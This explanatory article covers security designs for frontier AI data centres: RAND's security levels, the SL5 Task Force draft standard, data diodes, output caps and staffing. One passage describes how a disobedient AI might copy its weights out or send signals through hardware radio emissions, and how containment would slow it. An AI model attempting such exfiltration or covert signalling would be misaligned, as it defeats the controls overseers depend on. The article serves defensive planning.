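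One option is to install spare chips and leave the broken ones in place. At that failure rate, about 16 of the 72 chips would have failed after five years, so the owner would have to buy over a fifth of the rack as spares or accept a gradual loss of capacity. The wiring also affects whether the remaining chips can keep working. Petrie and Aarne think working around failures would be easier in Nvidia's racks, where the chips connect through central switches, than in Google's grid layout, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

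Smaller enclosures need opening less often, but there are more of them to build, and each has to fit closely around a particular chip. Larger enclosures are quicker to design. Petrie and Aarne point out that in the extreme case the "secure enclosure" could be the entire data centre, so security would again depend on walls and guards.

If technicians have to open the boxes, an attacker can disguise tampering as a repair. The operator can require a work order for every opening, have a second person watch, record the number of the new seal, and test the server before it gets any keys. A good enclosure helps because a technician can't open it unnoticed between scheduled repairs.

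### What the guards still have to watch

Without confidential computing, anyone with an administrator's password could copy weights from a server's memory, perhaps from another continent. If the encryption works and the software has no serious flaws, confidential computing prevents this. It then also protects the weights from a burglar who unplugs a server and carries it away, because the processor loses its memory key when the power goes off. The main remaining threat is people who can open a server that will later be put back into use.

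In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, a 5 per cent annual failure rate means about 14 repairs a day. If a second person watches each repair for an hour, the work takes fewer than three full-time staff. Repairs to other parts might double or triple that number, but a large site can afford it. The site still needs its fence and patrols, because encrypting memory doesn't protect the building from fire, and a stolen GPU is worth as much to a thief without the weights.

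## A data centre designed to resist the most capable states

Having a second person watch each repair makes theft hard for one dishonest technician. But a government that wants a model's weights could bribe both people, tamper with the spare part before delivery and attack the network at around the same time. Two designs try to withstand such an attacker. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains draft rules for sites where a developer trains and studies its most sensitive models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a site that only runs finished models.

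### The five levels and what followed

Both designs aim for the top of the scale that RAND published in 2024 after interviewing 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The table gives examples of physical measures that fit each level, not RAND's full list.

| Level | Meant to stop | Physical measures that fit it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Locked doors and ordinary office security |
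| SL2 | A capable professional (OC2) | Visitor checks, badges, and weights kept off laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders (OC3) | Guards and cameras around the few monitored places that hold the weights |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states (OC4) | Searches for hidden devices, and tighter limits on who can touch the machines |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Networks with no outside connection, a physical cap on outgoing data, and two people present at all times |

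RAND generally assigned a security measure to the lowest level meant to stop attackers capable of the attack it prevents. Eight of the 38 attack routes it listed were probably beyond any attacker below OC4, so only SL4 and SL5 need defences against them.

According to the standard, a system at SL5, the highest level, "could plausibly thwart" a top-priority state operation. Nobody can honestly claim much more, because a real test would require a state to try its hardest and then admit whether it had succeeded.

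Since 2024 several groups have tried to turn the scale into rules that a builder could follow. At a NIST workshop in July 2026, speakers gave talks on the SL5 standard and on a separate RAND standard for SL3. NIST's own draft from that month responds to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for standards for high-security AI data centres, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*.

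### Where the weights live under the SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wrote the standard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists AI developers, data-centre operators, chip providers and national security leaders among the participants. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Its draft, dated March 2026, therefore starts with things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and a staff-vetting system. The draft thanks OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief for their contributions, though they may not endorse all of it.

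Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself. They expect such a company to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so the company could accept restrictions that would ruin a public chatbot.

The design puts one protected network inside another. The outer one, the SL5 network, has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can join several sites, including an office in San Francisco, over encrypted links. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic.

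The "weight enclaves" inside this network hold the machines that train, run or study the most sensitive models. Only code that the company has tested and digitally signed can run there, and researchers can't write and run code interactively. Experiments, including those that an AI has written for itself, take place in the outer network. Each enclave must fit in one building, and no network cable may connect it directly to another enclave. The task force hasn't decided whether an enclave should be a set of racks, a room or a whole building.

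### Rules borrowed from the intelligence agencies

American intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive papers and computers in rooms that meet Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705). The SL5 standard applies many of the same rules to every place where someone can reach the protected network. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell that muffles speech and blocks radio signals. The standard forbids wireless devices and allows windows only where a safety code requires them. People enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind a colleague.

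A company that only wants to protect its weights can leave out some ICD 705 rules that it would need against sabotage or the theft of know-how. Soundproofing is an obvious candidate, because a terabyte of weights is too much data to leak through overheard conversation.

ICD 705 also requires guards to respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the secret material is locked in an approved container and within five if it is in the open. A running server can't go in a safe, so the five-minute limit presumably applies. The walls and doors then have to delay an intruder for at least five minutes after the alarm, and a site far from the nearest police station will need its own response team.

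The standard sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter a protected area without an escort, and two of them must be there at all times. An escort accompanies everyone else, including suppliers' technicians, and logs what they do. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes more than eight full-time staff. A site worth billions can easily pay them, but it may struggle to find enough people who pass the checks and want the job.

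Those checks are extensive for a private employer. Applicants fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and the company repeats the screening every 13 to 18 months. Mid-level and senior staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Written rules make it easier to dismiss people who break them, but someone like Linwei Ding, who hid his Chinese business connections from Google, could also leave such connections off the form.

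Thiergart and colleagues say that private vetting may not be good enough and that developers may need the government's help. Companies are already recruiting people who know how spies work. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. Such recruits can recognise an approach by a foreign service, but they can't use the government's records or legal powers.

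The draft is weaker on who approves the building. It lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify that a room meets the rules, though it lists this as an open question. A security chief who finds a fault a week before a big training run will be under heavy pressure to overlook it. An outside inspector with the power to refuse approval would cost comparatively little.

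### What a limit on outgoing data can do

An enclave still has to send something out, or nobody could use the model. The standard puts a hardware cap on the rate at which data can leave, so that changing a software setting can't raise it. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits, and the cap is one megabit per second:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds ≈ 93 days.

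A thief would have to keep the link full for three months, crowding out legitimate traffic, while guards and monitoring software looked for the cause. A thief who used only a tenth of the capacity to avoid attention would need two and a half years, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their original size would lower the model's quality somewhat but cut the time on a full link to 23 days, so the owner should allow for compression when setting the cap. The task force hasn't yet proposed a figure for the cap.

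The calculation assumes that data can leave only through the link. If somebody can carry a drive through the door, or a contractor has left a maintenance line connected, the cap is useless. The standard itself creates an exception by requiring larger transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted drives. A courier can carry two terabytes in an afternoon, which would take the link half a year to send. The owner therefore has to count the drives, store their keys separately, and search people on the way out. The cap also does little to protect a training method that fits on one page.

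Thiergart and colleagues add the assumption that the weights are much larger than the output people need. This is true for a research group. At one megabit per second, the link carries about 125,000 characters of plain text a second, enough to serve about 600 people at once if each receives 200 characters a second. A public chatbot with ten million simultaneous users would need 16 gigabits per second, and at that speed a terabyte leaves in just over eight minutes. Dividing the users among many enclaves wouldn't help against an attacker who got into all of them and took a different piece of the model from each.

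Owners can save capacity by trimming the output. The standard suggests removing the text a model generates while reasoning, or sending out a summary of an experiment instead of all the results. If the output still isn't small compared with the weights, the standard calls for other controls.

The cap also slows down a model that tries to copy itself out of the data centre. The standard treats a disobedient AI as a kind of insider, and suggests that an advanced one might send messages by varying its hardware's radio emissions. To weaken these signals, it proposes shielded racks that let through one ten-billionth of their power. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that no system could indefinitely contain an AI far more capable than people, but that strong containment could give people more time.

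### RAND's design and its one-way links

RAND makes the problem easier by leaving out training. Its secure inference data centre would hold a finished model and answer questions with it. The design combines strict partitioning, one-way data links and mathematical proofs that important components behave as intended.

Partitioning divides the system into parts that have as little contact as possible, so that an intruder who takes over one part doesn't get the rest. For example, the machine that receives questions doesn't need to read the weights.

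A one-way link, or data diode, typically has a light source at one end of a fibre and a light detector at the other. It has no return path, so no hacker or careless administrator can reverse the link with software. An ordinary firewall filters traffic using software, which a hacker can bypass or an administrator can misconfigure.

A diode pointing into the site can deliver questions without letting any weights out, and one pointing out can deliver answers without letting any commands in. An inference site needs both, and a thief might hide pieces of the weights among the answers. Diodes therefore don't replace the cap on outgoing data, but they do leave the owner with only one exit to watch. Because the sender gets no confirmation that a message has arrived, the operator has to send extra data to correct errors or accept that some messages will be lost.

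The proofs, known as formal verification, go further than testing. If a gate should pass only plain text of up to 10,000 characters, a tester could send it a million messages and miss the one that breaks it, while a proof covers every possible message. But the proof shows only that the gate follows its rule. If the rule allows any text, the gate will correctly pass weights that someone has disguised as text. Proofs also take a lot of work for large systems, which is one reason RAND wants equipment with as few features as possible.

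In March 2026, Steve Comer of RAND and the consultant William Young presented a similar set of choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They began with the losses an owner can't accept, listed the steps the work requires and removed every feature those steps didn't need. The resulting design has custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, few deliveries and hardly any staff on site. They accepted that the service would be slow and sometimes unavailable.

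Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". This is in tension with the SL5 standard, which adds controls to an existing NIST catalogue. Additions are easier for a company that already follows the catalogue. On security alone, Comer and Young are probably right, since a connection that doesn't exist needs no guarding, but their method of removing features suits a building with one simple job. A research site can't remove them so freely, because researchers don't know in advance what they will need.

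### What the protection costs

Developers improve their models and repair faults every few weeks, but a sealed site's software is fixed, so it runs the old version until someone brings in a new one and checks it. RAND accepts that such limits rule out most customers, and recommends its design for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects.

For researchers, the main drawback of an SL5 site would be delay. If testing and signing added an hour to every change, a researcher who used to try ten changes a day would spend the whole day waiting. AI could do some of the checking, but attackers could then target the AI. Incoming data must also wait in a separate area for screening, because it might contain examples meant to corrupt the model. According to the standard, no known method reliably finds such examples when a skilled attacker has written them.

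Training one model across several sites may become impossible. The chips would normally exchange updates constantly, but under the standard most of that data would have to be carried between sites on storage drives. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily updates as one speculative workaround. A company that needs more chips than one building can hold would have to find a training method that tolerates such long gaps, and nobody knows whether the resulting model would be as good.

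Staffing is another obstacle. Thiergart said in 2025 that American security clearances take too long for the AI industry, that developers employ many foreign researchers they can't replace, and that few engineers would agree to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. She also thought that the extreme compartmentalisation usual in government programmes would reduce productivity too much. The standard partly addresses her concerns by allowing staff to work in a city if their office follows the same building rules, but they still can't bring a phone.

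A developer that accepts all this alone may fall behind its rivals. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat these companies' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. That seems right for SL5, since outsiders would bear much of the harm from model theft or sabotage. Thiergart has suggested rewards such as cheaper power or exemptions from building rules, which resemble Arnab Datta's special compute zones.

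### Who could build one, and where developers stand

RAND says its inference centres "can be implemented today using proven technologies". It also recommends starting work on detailed designs and prototypes, so it evidently means that the centres need no new inventions, even though construction could not begin immediately.

The task force gives itself until 2028 or 2029 because it wants to protect training and research as well. This requires chips that resist physical tampering and protect their memory without relying on the server's ordinary processor. Current commercial chips fall short on both. Chip makers have to design in these features from the start, so a developer that requests them after a chip is finished has to wait for a later generation.

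Thiergart wondered in 2025 whether a company could run models for users at all under SL5. RAND says it can, for a few patient users with a serious need. Neither design offers a way to protect a model at this level while hundreds of millions of people use it.

The leading developers are still far from SL5. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Another summary, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), puts both companies below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former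 deputy national security adviser, said developers could do much more and the government should require it.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable, because an outsider can easily miss defences that a company keeps secret. But Faisal also reports that Anthropic's own August risk report described sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of newly found software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, meets that standard. A company has little reason to understate its own security, so this admission is better evidence than the anonymous ratings.

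Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most developers were near the end of SL2. If that estimate and the new ratings are both about right, the two companies have gained less than one level in a year and a half. They would need to gain two more in the next two or three years to meet the task force's date, and the higher levels are harder to reach.

### Bombs, power cuts and threats to staff

Both designs are mainly meant to keep secrets in and to stop anyone from altering the model or its hardware. Keeping the machines running gets much less attention, so a developer could carry out either design in full and still lose its data centre to a drone.

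Thiergart and colleagues list availability among their goals, alongside secrecy and integrity, but their draft doesn't mention bombardment or power cuts. Its rule on power equipment is meant to stop secrets from leaking along the cable, and the closest it comes to the subject is an open question about whether separate secure areas may share power, cooling and fire protection. This is partly because the NIST catalogue it builds on already covers emergency power and backup sites. Still, the draft is meant to deal first with whatever takes years to prepare, which surely includes a blast-resistant roof or a location out of missile range.

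RAND's summary of its design lists secrecy and integrity as the aims and doesn't mention air attack or loss of power either. Comer and Young accept interruptions from the start. An analyst who can wait a day can tolerate them, but they make the design a poor fit for emergency response, which RAND recommends as a use. An earthquake or a war can cut the power just when people need answers. An emergency service would want at least two such sites, far apart and on different power grids.

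Some of the secrecy rules would make it harder to survive an attack. AWS customers in Bahrain had a month to copy their data abroad over the network. An SL5 developer would have to send its weights by courier, possibly through closed airspace, so it should set up a second enclave in a safer place long before it needs one, which the standard allows. The developer should also agree in advance with the fire brigade about who may enter a burning hall, because firefighters will not wait for two escorts. After a fire, it would have to inspect every machine that outsiders could have touched.

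Coercion also gets little direct attention. RAND's 2024 list of attack routes included extortion, but neither the SL5 draft nor the summary of RAND's newer design names threats against staff, though the task force has put its detailed staff rules in a separate document. Some of the draft's rules would still help. A state that threatens one employee's parents would have to get past the second person in the room, and the duty to report foreign contacts may bring the threat to light. When a site has very few trusted people, a foreign intelligence service has only a few people to target, so the owner should protect them and their families at home as well as at work.

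The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national deterrence policy as the most important improvement in AI security, ahead of any technical measure. Through such a policy, the US government would tell other governments what to expect if they stole or sabotaged American AI. The threat of retaliation might deter a state from a missile attack, which no enclave or diode can do, but only a government can make that threat credible.
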